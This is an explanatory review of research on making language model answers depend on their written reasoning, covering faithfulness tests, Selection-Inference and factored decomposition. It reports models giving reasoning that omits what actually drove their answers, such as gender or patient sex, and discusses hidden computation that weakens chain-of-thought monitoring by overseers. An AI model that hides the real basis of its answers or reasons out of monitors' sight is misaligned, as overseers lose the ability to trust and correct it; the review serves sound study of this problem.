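# Making Language Model Outputs Depend on Written Reasoning and Plans

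## What it means for an answer to depend on written reasoning

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The text it can use at each step is called its context. For each token, it also computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it can use again when producing later tokens through a mechanism called attention. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They may then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and each update makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

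Models tend to do better on hard questions when they write out steps before answering. These steps are usually called a chain of thought, or written reasoning. The "reasoning models" that spread from late 2024 produce a great deal of it; Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes them as models that show their working. A plan is text meant to guide a model, or an agent (a model that takes actions such as running commands), by stating what it will do next. Neither kind of text necessarily affects the output. A model can write four correct steps and then give the same answer it would have given without them. Since about 2022, researchers have proposed designs and training methods meant to ensure that changing the text changes the output.

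A model reads a question q, writes reasoning r, and then gives an answer a. For example, q might be "A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 10 pencils. How many are left?" The model writes "3 x 12 = 36. 36 - 10 = 26" as r and gives 26 as a. We can test whether a depends on r with a counterfactual edit, which is a deliberate change to a reasoning step. Here, we change the first step to "3 x 12 = 38", delete the second, and let the model finish. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, it should now be 28. If it is still 26, it came from something other than the edited step, probably the question, which is still in the context.

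### Why ordinary chain of thought forces nothing

A model that writes r and then a, with q in view throughout, computes

p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) p(a | q, r).

The first factor is the probability of the reasoning given the question, and the second is the probability of the answer given both. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any model. Because the second factor depends on q as well as r, it allows a direct path, by which the question affects the answer without passing through the written reasoning. At one extreme, p(a | q, r) equals p(a | q), and the reasoning has no effect on the answer once the question is given. At the other, it equals p(a | r), and the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. Both extremes give 26 on the pencil sum, so rewarding correct answers does not favour one over the other.

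The designs in this field aim at the second extreme:

p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) p(a | r).

Here a is independent of q once r is fixed. The question affects the answer only through the text, so the answer can carry no more information about the question than the text does. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful reasoning process by this condition. Other researchers use "faithful" to mean that the text gives the real reasons for the answer, and the two meanings cause a good deal of confusion.

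Wang and colleagues point to a practical obstacle to training every model this way. Training data usually contain the right answer, but many different chains of reasoning could lead to it, so a model trained to make r determine a by itself may learn to write text that just gives the answer away. If the answer is 26, an r consisting only of "26" satisfies the second factorisation. Keeping q in view helps the model write and interpret its steps, but it also lets the model answer from q without using r.

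"Given r" is also ambiguous. It can mean the words of the reasoning, or the hidden states that the model computed while writing those words with the question in its context. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put rows of meaningless dots between a question and the place for its answer. On small systems of equations, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an openly available model, rose from 31% to 61%, and the intermediate values of the calculation were readable in the hidden states at the dots. Transplanting those states from one problem into another made the first problem's answer much more probable in the second. Hidden states can therefore carry information that is missing from the text. A text bottleneck, in which a later stage receives only the written text from the earlier stage, blocks this information, but hiding the question from the answer while keeping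 the states over the reasoning does not.

### Dependence, sufficiency and faithfulness

Closing the direct path is a fact about the system's wiring. What people want from the text comes under three further headings, which are easy to run together:

- Causal dependence: the answer changes when someone changes the written reasoning and holds everything else fixed.
- Sufficiency: the written reasoning alone, without the question, is enough to produce the answer.
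- Faithfulness: the written reasoning states the considerations that in fact produced the answer.

The pencil sum can show each of them without the other two. For example, training might leave a model with a private code in which the phrase "let us count carefully" stands for 36. The model writes that phrase, takes the 10 from the question, and answers 26. Changing the phrase changes the answer, so the answer depends on it. But nobody could get 26 from the phrase alone, and it states none of the arithmetic.

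Written reasoning can be sufficient for an answer that does not depend on it. Suppose a model writes the ordinary steps, "3 x 12 = 36. 36 - 10 = 26", but takes its answer from a copy of the puzzle it memorised during training. Anyone who reads those steps can produce 26 without seeing the question. But editing them would not change the model's answer, and they misdescribe where it came from.

Finally, suppose the same model writes "This is a familiar puzzle and the answer comes from memory." The text is faithful because it is true, but deleting it does not change the model's answer of 26.

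In real models, an answer can need the written reasoning and still be influenced by something the reasoning leaves out. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a thyroid diagnosis task and looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs on everyday questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The rate reached 13% in one production model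 and was far lower in reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1.

### The standard tests

Dependence is the easiest of the three to measure because it only takes an edit and a second run. A truncation test cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the answer stays the same. With the pencils, the experimenter might stop the model after "3 x 12 = 36", or before it has written anything, and ask for an answer. If the model answers 26 at every cut, it did not need the later steps. A corruption test puts a mistake into the reasoning, as with the 38 above, and checks whether the answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a change may only show that the answer follows a conclusion stated in the text, which gives little evidence about the steps before it. The filler test replaces the reasoning with uninformative text such as dots. If the model is still more accurate than it is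 with no text at all, the extra room for computation is helping, regardless of the text's content.

Two more tests come from mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that separates a cause's direct effect from the effect that runs through an intermediate variable. The controlled direct effect, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) defines it, is the effect of changing the cause while the experimenter holds the intermediate variable fixed. For language models the cause is q and the intermediate variable is r. Write q' for an altered question, r' for reasoning that fits it, and Acc(q, r) for the accuracy of the answer when the model sees q and r. Then, in the form that Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, use,

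indirect effect = Acc(q, r) - Acc(q, r')

direct effect = Acc(q, r) - Acc(q', r).

Suppose q' has 5 boxes, so its answer is 50. The controlled indirect effect is measured by keeping the 3-box question and swapping in the 5-box reasoning. A model that relies on the written reasoning now answers 50, and accuracy drops sharply. The controlled direct effect is measured by keeping the 3-box reasoning and swapping in the 5-box question. A model that relies on the written reasoning still answers 26, while one that goes back to the question answers 50. The designs are meant to produce a large indirect effect and a small direct one.

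Paul and colleagues built their swaps the same way, for example turning "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" into the same question about Neptune. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it altered reasoning. On grade-school math problems, swapping the reasoning lowered the older ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points, while swapping the question lowered it by 1. For GPT-4, the stronger model, swapping the reasoning lowered accuracy by 21 points and swapping the question lowered it by 30.

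Truncation tests whether a model's answer needs the written reasoning, while substitution tests whether the reasoning can override an answer the model could reach without it. A model can score high on one and low on the other. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) removed the reasoning altogether, and at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of 20 pairings of model and dataset. Substituting wrong reasoning flipped more answers, including over half for every model on a task about spotting anachronisms, which the models could do without written reasoning.

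### Early results

Most of these tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which ran them on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Reliance on the written reasoning varied widely by task. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and one of elementary science facts. Corrupting the reasoning gave nearly the same ranking of tasks. The amount of reliance had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy, which is odd if the model works out its answer in the text. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one did, presumably because the larger model could already answer without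 help. Lanham and colleagues noted that each test can rule out one way for reasoning to be unfaithful, but none can prove it faithful, because nobody had independent access to the model's real process.

One of their findings no longer holds for newer models. They saw no gain from filler text and concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of written reasoning. The DeepSeek result with dots contradicts this, and Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that many of 13 frontier models gain from meaningless text, by up to 13 percentage points.

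The truncation result has held up better, even for models trained specifically to reason at length. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. This probability usually jumps to a high value well before the reasoning ends, often in a single step, and then stays there. Stopping the model after the jump shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. The answer may well still depend on the steps before the jump.

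### Does training change the dependence?

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of models on six tasks in arithmetic, mathematics and logic. The groups were ordinary models, distilled reasoning models (fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model), and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, with a program checking the final answer.

The researchers tested whether the text affects the answer by replacing the reasoning with random reasoning and keeping the question. They tested whether the question affects the answer directly by keeping the reasoning and adding a false hint to the question, of the form "I think the answer is w". They used McNemar's test (p < 0.01) to judge whether accuracy had fallen significantly. On three-digit multiplication, random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%, while the false hint did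 not lower it. The researchers call this pattern a causal chain and treat it as the ideal. Reasoning models write a long exploratory "thinking" passage and then a shorter set of steps, so the researchers randomised each in turn and counted the text as affecting the answer if either change had an effect.

Counting model-task pairs by which intervention lowered accuracy gives the following.

| What lowered accuracy | Ordinary models (30 pairs) | Distilled (18 pairs) | With reinforcement learning (12 pairs) |
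|---|---|---|---|
| Random reasoning only (the ideal) | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| False hint only | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The ideal pattern appears in 30% of cases for ordinary models, 50% for distilled ones and 83% for the last group. The last group contains only QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1's training also included distillation. Distillation by itself may add nothing, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, showed the pattern on three of six tasks, the same number as the distilled model built on the same base.

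The bottom row of the table is somewhat suspect. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.2% with random reasoning, and the hint made no difference either. Since the reasoning in the context was useless, the correct answers can only have come from the question. A null result for the hint therefore means that a false suggestion failed to mislead the model, not that the direct path from question to answer is closed. The same goes for the cases in the "ideal" row.

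A training run on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, supports the same conclusion. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the number of ideal tasks rose from one to four out of six, but the average effect of randomising the reasoning, as a share of the largest possible effect, fell from 61.2% to 58.7%. In the tasks that changed category, the effect of the hint fell (from 7.5% to 5.5% on average). In one logic task it fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%, which was enough to make it statistically insignificant. On addition, the hint's effect grew from 7.2% to 20.4%. Reinforcement learning seems to have made this model less sensitive to the hint on most tasks, but it is doubtful that it made the answers depend more on the written reasoning.

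### What an overseer gains from dependence

Developers increasingly use a second model to monitor AI agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the typical practice, in which the monitor reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them, to stop the agent before it does harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this text as a rare chance to catch an intention to misbehave, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one.

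Overseeing a model by reading and editing its reasoning works only if the output depends on that text. An overseer who corrects "3 x 12 = 38" to 36 fixes the answer only if the answer depends on that line. Deleting a harmful step from an agent's plan has no effect if the agent's next action comes straight from the original request, and approving a harmless plan gives no assurance about an action that the plan did not produce. Even when the output does depend on the text, the text may not be honest, as the thyroid cases show.

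To the extent that ordinary models' answers depend on written reasoning, it is largely because the models can't work them out without writing down the steps. This limitation is shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, can do more reasoning without writing any, and it expects monitoring through the text to get harder as models improve. A model that can do the pencil sum without writing the steps will still answer 26 whatever the text says, unless something in its design or training stops it from working out the answer directly from the question.

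## Selection-Inference: reasoning steps that cannot see the question

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022), from DeepMind, splits each reasoning step between two modules. The first reads the question and picks out some facts. The second sees only those facts and writes down what follows from them. This split lets the method use the question to find relevant facts while preventing the second module from answering straight from it. The method is an early text bottleneck, applied at every reasoning step instead of once before the answer.

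### One round at a time

The method is for problems that come with a list of statements. The list contains everything needed for the answer, usually mixed with irrelevant material. Write C_t for the list at the start of round t and q for the question. Each round computes

s_t = Select(q, C_t)

f_t = Infer(s_t)

C_{t+1} = C_t ∪ {f_t}.

The selection module reads the question and the whole list, then returns a few statements, s_t. The inference module reads s_t and writes one new statement, f_t. A program adds f_t to the list and starts the next round. In the original version, the program stops after a fixed number of rounds and takes the last f_t as the answer.

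Both modules can be the same off-the-shelf language model with different prompts, each containing a handful of worked examples. When Creswell and colleagues let the model write out its selection freely, it often made facts up, so they had the program choose from the list of statements instead. The program computes how probable the model finds each statement as the next piece of text, adds the most probable one to the selection and the prompt, and repeats this until the selection is long enough. Fine-tuned models allow a quicker method, in which the program numbers the statements, the model outputs only numbers, and the program looks them up. With both methods, the selection can contain only statements from the list.

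The following puzzle is a shortened version of one from the same paper.

1. Rough things are white.
2. If Erin is smart and rough, then Erin is white.
3. If something is blue and white, then it is not quiet.
4. Erin is green.
5. Erin is rough.
6. Erin is blue.

The question is whether the statement "Erin is not quiet" is true. In round one, the selection module should output "1, 5". The inference module then reads "Rough things are white. We know that Erin is rough. Therefore," and writes "Erin is white", which becomes statement 7. In round two, the selection module outputs "3, 6, 7", and the inference module writes "Erin is not quiet" without having read the question. This matches the statement in the question, so the answer is "true".

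### Results from prompting alone

Creswell and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model and five worked examples per prompt. Five tasks came from bAbI, which has short stories and animal puzzles with one-word answers, and five came from ProofWriter, which has rule puzzles like Erin's that need up to five steps. Average accuracy was 58.75% with Selection-Inference, 41.32% with chain of thought using the same worked examples, and 2.94% when the model answered directly. A model forty times larger reached 44.03% with chain of thought.

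The 2.94% makes the gain look bigger than it was, because direct answers had to match the reference wording exactly. When the same model only had to choose between options, it scored 57.31% (59.21% in the conference version of *Selection-Inference* (2023)). Choosing is easier than writing, so these figures are not comparable with the 58.75%, but they suggest that much of the failure was due to format. Chain of thought is the fairer comparison, though Selection-Inference still had some help on ProofWriter because the researchers ran it for as many rounds as the proof needed, which effectively gave it the proof's length.

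### Stopping and searching

In practice, nobody knows the length of the proof in advance. Three months later, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) added a way to decide when to stop and a way to search for better proofs. It used separate fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models for selection, inference and the two new components.

The halter determines when to stop and turns the last conclusion into an answer. After each round, it takes the question and the newest conclusion as input and outputs whether the question can be answered. If it outputs "no", another round begins. If it outputs "yes", it gets a new prompt containing the conclusion and the multiple-choice options but not the question, and picks the option that best matches the conclusion. If it never outputs "yes" within the allowed number of rounds, the system returns "Unknown".

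For true-or-false puzzles like Erin's, one prompt does both jobs, and that prompt contains the question. Creswell and Shanahan accepted this because the question alone doesn't reveal the answer. Every puzzle about a statement has a counterpart about its negation, so a model using only the question would be right half the time.

The value function is a model that reads the question, the list and the steps so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct, meaning logically sound and on the shortest path in the reference proof. To make incorrect steps for training, the researchers took correct ones, replaced a supporting statement with a random one, and had the inference module draw a conclusion from the altered set.

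The system uses these estimates in a beam search, which develops several unfinished proofs at once. It generates P candidates for the first step and keeps the best B. It then generates P continuations of each, scores all B × P, and keeps the best B again. It repeats this until every remaining proof has halted.

The tests used ProofWriter and EntailmentBank, a set of grade-school science questions with four options and written proofs. EntailmentBank's Task 1 supplies only the statements that the proof needs, and Task 2 adds distractors. There were three baselines:

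- "Proof only" writes its proof with the question in view and in its own words, then uses the same halter.
- "Proof and answer" writes the proof and then the answer with everything in view, much like ordinary chain of thought.
- EntailmentWriter is an earlier proof-writing system, which the researchers extended to give answers.

All figures are percentages.

| System | ProofWriter, overall | ProofWriter, five steps | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 2 problems with invented facts |
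|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference | 78.3 | 38.4 | 72.4 | 55.9 | 0 |
| Selection-Inference with search | 88.1 | 63.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 0 |
| Proof only | 79.9 | 44.6 | 78.5 | 60.3 | 23 |
| Proof only with search | 85.4 | 56.8 | 82.9 | 76.2 | 40 |
| Proof and answer | 65.4 | 60.4 | 64.6 | 7.8 | 60 |
| EntailmentWriter | 53.5 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 0 |

Without search, the restrictions make Selection-Inference less accurate than the proof-only model in all four accuracy columns. With search, it is more accurate than the proof-only model on ProofWriter, especially on the five-step puzzles, but it still trails on Task 2, by 72.9% to 76.2%. However, the proof-only model made up facts on 40% of the Task 2 problems, so its proofs are a poor guide to why its answers were right. Made-up facts were a problem only on the science questions. On ProofWriter, every system made up facts on 4%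 of problems or fewer.

### Connected and valid traces

Creswell and Shanahan define a reasoning step as a selection and the conclusion drawn from it, and a trace as the original list of statements plus a sequence of steps. A trace is connected if every statement in every selection is either on the original list or the conclusion of an earlier step. A trace is valid if it is connected and each conclusion follows logically from its selection.

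The design guarantees connected traces, although the system still used unlisted facts on 1% of Task 1 problems. The researchers attribute this to badly formed output from the selection module, which a program could filter out. By design, the inference module also never reads the question. This removes a source of error in EntailmentWriter, which often wrote a final conclusion on ProofWriter that helped to answer the question but did not follow from the statements it had selected.

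A connected trace can still be invalid, because nothing forces the inference module to reason correctly. On Erin's puzzle, the fine-tuned model took a different route from the one shown above. It selected statement 2, the rule about being smart and rough, together with "Erin is green" and "Erin is rough", and concluded that Erin is white. The list contains no statement that Erin is smart, so the trace is invalid, even though the conclusion is true because of statement 1 and the final answer was right.

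Given a good selection, the inference module was at least 99.9% accurate at every depth of ProofWriter. On the harder science questions in EntailmentBank, only 64% of its conclusions matched the reference by an automatic similarity measure, although some of the others may have been acceptable. In one trace, the system combined the statements that doing chores is a learned characteristic and that inherited characteristics are the opposite of learned ones, and wrongly concluded that doing chores is inherited. It recovered because no later step used that conclusion.

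For the conference version of *Selection-Inference*, two of the researchers rated 50 traces from each of the five bAbI tasks. All the selections came from the story, compared with an average of 52% for chain of thought. But only 60% of the selections were logically suitable, compared with 47% for chain of thought, and 56% of the conclusions followed, compared with 38%. On the hardest task, which requires combining three facts from a story, 12% of selections were suitable and 2% of conclusions were correct. Ensuring that the facts come from the story therefore helps much less when the model is bad at choosing among them.

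The halter can also choose an answer that does not follow logically from the trace. In one example, the question was which type of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator. The last conclusion in the trace was that air formed close to the ocean would be warm, and the halter picked "moist and warm" over "dry and warm". The conclusion does not mention moisture, so the halter presumably drew that part from its training. The written reasoning was not quite sufficient for the answer, even though the halter's final prompt left out the question.

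### Testing whether answers depend on the facts

Creswell and Shanahan call the list of statements the context, and ran two tests that tamper with it. Both used the system without search.

The random-context test pairs each Task 1 question with the list from a different question. A system that relies on the list should then fail. Selection-Inference answered 9.4% of questions correctly, down from 72.4%. The proof-and-answer model still got 30.0% right, down from 64.6%, and EntailmentWriter got 23.0%, down from 50.0%.

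This comparison is weak evidence that the baselines were answering from memory. With four options, random guessing would score 25%, which is about what both baselines scored. Selection-Inference scored lower because, unlike the baselines, it can return "Unknown". The comparison is still useful because it shows that Selection-Inference usually declines to answer when the facts have nothing to do with the question.

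The incomplete-context test gives stronger evidence against the baselines. The researchers kept the ProofWriter rules that each proof needs but removed the facts, so no valid proof was possible. The proof-and-answer model fell only from 65.4% to 61.2%, and EntailmentWriter from 53.5% to 53.4%, so both were evidently making almost no use of the facts. Selection-Inference fell from 78.3% to 29.5% and returned "Unknown" on 69.7% of the puzzles.

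Selection-Inference returned "Unknown" on 69.7% of the puzzles and gave the correct answer on 29.5%, so it was right nearly every time it answered, even though no valid proof was available. The remaining rules probably reveal the answer. For example, if the selection module picks the rule "If Erin is smart and rough, then Erin is white" and the inference module ignores the conditions, the system will produce the right answer without any facts. Creswell and Shanahan mention this kind of leak for the baselines, but their own system seems to be affected too.

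Another way to test whether the answer depends on the trace is to edit it. Creswell and colleagues suggest that a person who spots a bad conclusion could replace it and rerun the later steps. The inference module has to work from the text it receives, so the edit carries through as long as the selections stay fixed. They may change in a live run, because the selection module receives the question and the whole list again in each round. If someone changes statement 7 to "Erin is not white", the module can leave out the edited statement or select statements 1 and 5 again, which brings back "Erin is white". The design guarantees that each conclusion comes from the selected text, but some statements in the trace may still not affect the answer.

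### Choosing evidence to fit an answer

The selection module also lets the question influence the answer in ways that the trace does not show. If the module's model already leans towards an answer, it can pick facts that lead there, and every inference in the trace could still be sound. Restricting it to listed statements does little to prevent this, because a list of 25 statements contains 300 different pairs, which gives the model many ways to steer the conclusion towards any of four options.

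One of the bAbI puzzles may illustrate this. Bernhard and Brian are white rhinos, Greg is a green rhino, and Julius is a rhino of unknown colour. Asked for Julius's colour, the system selected the facts about Greg and concluded that Julius is green. Creswell and colleagues count it as a strength that the trace shows which evidence produced the answer, which an answer alone would not. But the trace does not show why the system relied on the one green rhino rather than the two white ones.

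The problem was probably small in the 2022 systems. Creswell and Shanahan trained each module separately to imitate reference proofs, and never trained the whole pipeline to get answers right, so training did not reward the selection module for passing hints to the inference module. Logic puzzles also seldom have evidence on both sides. I would expect the risk to be larger if a developer rewarded the pipeline for correct final answers, because training would then reinforce any selection that led to the right option, whether or not the facts supported it. The risk is also larger for questions of judgement, since a list of true facts can often support either answer.

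*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to two related designs, isolated subquestions and formal solvers. In both, the model reads the full input when it chooses its subquestions or writes its program, so information it never mentions can affect those subquestions or that program. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and when the researchers swapped the applicants' genders, it preferred the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never credited gender. One cited the first woman's problem-solving skills, and another, after the swap, cited the second woman's age and experience. A selection module with the same preference could select those same facts and leave out gender.

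To remedy this, Luo and colleagues have the model answer a second time from a shortened question. A helper model first deletes any information that the explanation doesn't cite as influencing the original answer. They measured the correlation between each piece of information's effect on the answer and how often the explanation cited it. On questions with a planted hint, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. On questions designed to elicit social stereotypes, the gains were smaller and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

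This would remove gender from the nursing question, which is an improvement, but it might not help much with selective evidence. If the first explanation left out the man's strengths because the model preferred the woman, the model would then answer from a one-sided list, and its original preference would still decide the outcome.

### What the method needs

The most restrictive requirement of Selection-Inference is that someone has to supply all the facts. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise this in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, and their results give an idea of how much it matters. Their system, FAME, also builds proofs from selected statements, but it can look facts up. It answered 91.5% of EntailmentBank questions correctly when given exactly the facts it needed, 78.2% when distractors were added, and 67.1% when it had to find the facts itself. Selection-Inference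 with search scored 83.2% and 72.9% in the first two settings, although FAME's models were much smaller. Hong and colleagues attribute FAME's higher scores to its planning, which looks several steps ahead before choosing the next one.

FAME also handles the question differently, by turning each option into a statement, trying to prove every one, and picking the option with the best proof. It looks for evidence to fit an answer, but it does so for all the answers, which seems a reasonable response to one-sided selection.

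Good performance also requires worked proofs for training, which few real tasks have. Creswell and colleagues' method reached 57.93% accuracy on ProofWriter when given only a handful of examples, and 78.95% after they fine-tuned the two modules on reference proofs.

The conference version of *Selection-Inference* argues that the method need not take more computation than chain of thought, because a selection and a conclusion together contain about as many tokens as one ordinary reasoning step. This holds for the text generated in a single run, but it leaves out the computation used to reread the list in every round. Search multiplies both the generation and the rereading. With four candidates per step, two surviving proofs and five rounds, the system generates and scores 4 + 4 × 8 = 36 steps. Each step takes one call for selection, one for inference and one for the value function, for a total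 of 108 calls, not counting calls to the halter.

### Later work

Recent work mostly treats Selection-Inference as a way to get more accurate answers. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), for example, lists it among methods that improve results by spending more computation on each question. It no longer compares well by that standard. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) reran it on five sets of logic puzzles and compared its proof accuracy with that of chain of thought. Selection-Inference was more accurate on GPT-4o-mini (55.8% against 51.2%) but slightly less accurate on two stronger models, GPT-4o (70.4% against 72.0%) and Llama-3.3 70B (70.6% against 73.6%). Splitting up the steps seems to have helped models that could not manage several at once, which is less of a problem for stronger models.

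He and Roy identify two weaknesses in Selection-Inference. First, a step does not have to build on earlier ones, so the reasoning can lose direction or repeat itself. One of the highest-rated traces in the 2022 follow-up contains the same step three times in a row. Second, the selection module has to find the right combination of facts and rules at once, which gets much harder as the list grows. Their system, LogicTree, starts from a single fact, has the model pick the rules relevant to it, and applies one rule at a time. If a rule needs another fact, the model looks for it on the list. An ordinary program decides what to explore next and backtracks from dead ends. With GPT-4o, LogicTree reached 95.6%.

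LogicTree, the best-performing descendant of Selection-Inference, is designed for accuracy, but it also gives the question less influence over the selection, which leaves less room for choosing evidence to fit an answer. As He and Roy describe it, the model picks rules for their relevance to a fact, and the statement to be proved affects the search mainly through a word-overlap score that sets its order and a check on each new conclusion.

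Other modular systems have dropped the bottleneck. The pipeline in *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge* (2026) separates planning from looking up facts, but gives the question back to the module that writes the final answer, so that module can answer from the question directly. Later work has kept the distinction between connected and correct steps. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for finding unfaithful reasoning steps, scores errors of grounding and errors of inference separately. Gemma-4-31B, an openly available model, scored about 77 out of 100 at detecting each kind. A selection module that can only point to listed statements cannot invent premises, but the inferences still need checking, and a checker at that level will miss many bad ones.

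## Factored decomposition: answering subquestions in separate contexts

Unlike Selection-Inference, the related idea of factored cognition doesn't need someone to supply the facts. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research group Ought, describes it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks, so that workers who don't know the overall problem can solve it together. Ought illustrates this with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to assistants who are just as capable, have the same 15 minutes, and work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Each assistant can have 100 assistants too, and so on. Ought wanted to know which problems such a group could solve. The answer mattered for iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which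 developers train a model to imitate people doing the small tasks and then apply it repeatedly to do large ones.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a language model at Anthropic answer subquestions in separate contexts. They called this method factored decomposition and hoped it would make written reasoning more faithful, because a model that doesn't see the original question can't be influenced by anything in it.

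### Three stages

One of their examples asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, with "Yes" and "No" as the options.

1. Decomposition: the model reads the question and writes subquestions. Here they are "When was the band The Shins formed?" and "When was the band Paramore formed?"
2. Answering: a program puts each subquestion into a new context, without the original question or the other subquestions. The model answers 1996 to one and 2004 to the other.
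3. Recomposition: the model reads the original question again, along with the subquestions and their answers, and picks "Yes".

Some questions need several rounds. To find the maiden name of the wife of basketball's all-time leading scorer, the model first writes a subquestion about who holds the record, then a second one with a blank, "Who is the wife of ...?" When the first answer comes back, the model fills in the blank with "LeBron James", and the program sends the completed subquestion to another new context. This continues until the model signals that no more subquestions are needed.

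Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared factored decomposition with a variant in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers as one continuous text, in a context that includes the original question. This variant is ordinary chain of thought in a question-and-answer format, so the comparison helps separate the effect of answering subquestions in separate contexts from the effect of the format.

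Write u_i for a subquestion, v_i for its answer, and r_<i for the earlier pairs. Factored decomposition then computes

p(r, a | q) = [ ∏ p(u_i | q, r_<i) p(v_i | u_i) ] p(a | q, r).

The single-context variant replaces p(v_i | u_i) with p(v_i | q, r_<i, u_i). Isolation therefore removes q from only one of the three kinds of factor. Each subanswer can depend on the original question only through the text of its subquestion, but the final answer can still depend on the question directly.

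### The 2023 results

The model was an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets: HotpotQA (only the yes-or-no questions, which combine several facts), StrategyQA (questions whose reasoning steps are implicit), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions). The figures below are averages over the four datasets.

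| | Chain of thought | Single-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by corruption (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy after a wrong suggestion (%) | 64.7 | 56.5 | 72.6 |
| Loss of accuracy from the suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The truncation score is roughly the share of answers that differed from the final one, averaged over cuts of every length. With worked examples but no reasoning, the model's accuracy was 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy that chain of thought added.

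Most of the gain on the corruption test came from the question-and-answer format, which raised the share of changed answers from 9.6% to 28.7% without any isolation. Factored decomposition added only five more percentage points, and those may not come from isolation either. Its recomposition prompt described the subanswers as carefully selected for accuracy and included the instruction to "defer to them on all matters", which the prompts for the other two methods lacked. This instruction could also explain part of the rise in sensitivity to truncation.

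Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two thirds of the corrupted texts contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that holds for factored decomposition, a 33.6% rate of changed answers means that the model kept its answer in about half of the cases where it should have changed it.

### How the question still gets in

In the suggestion test, the user adds a sentence like "I think the correct answer is (B)", always naming a wrong option. With factored decomposition, a subanswer can't reflect this opinion unless a subquestion repeats it. That probably explains why factored decomposition lost less than half as much accuracy as chain of thought, and why it was the most accurate of the three methods on questions with a misleading suggestion, even though it was the least accurate on ordinary questions.

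The model still lost 9.2 points, because it reads the suggestion both when it writes the subquestions and when it picks the final answer. Subquestions can be slanted even when every subanswer is accurate. In the previous section's nursing job example, the woman's strengths included problem-solving and the man's included compassion. A model biased toward the woman could ask how much problem-solving matters in nursing and never ask about compassion. Gender would then decide the outcome, even though the subquestion would not mention it and the subanswer could be true. Factored decomposition leaves more room for slanting than Selection-Inference does, because the model can write subquestions on any topic and in any wording instead of only selecting facts from a fixed list.

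The model can also ignore the subanswers when it picks the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the subanswers occasionally supported more than one option, and the model still chose the correct one without writing down why.

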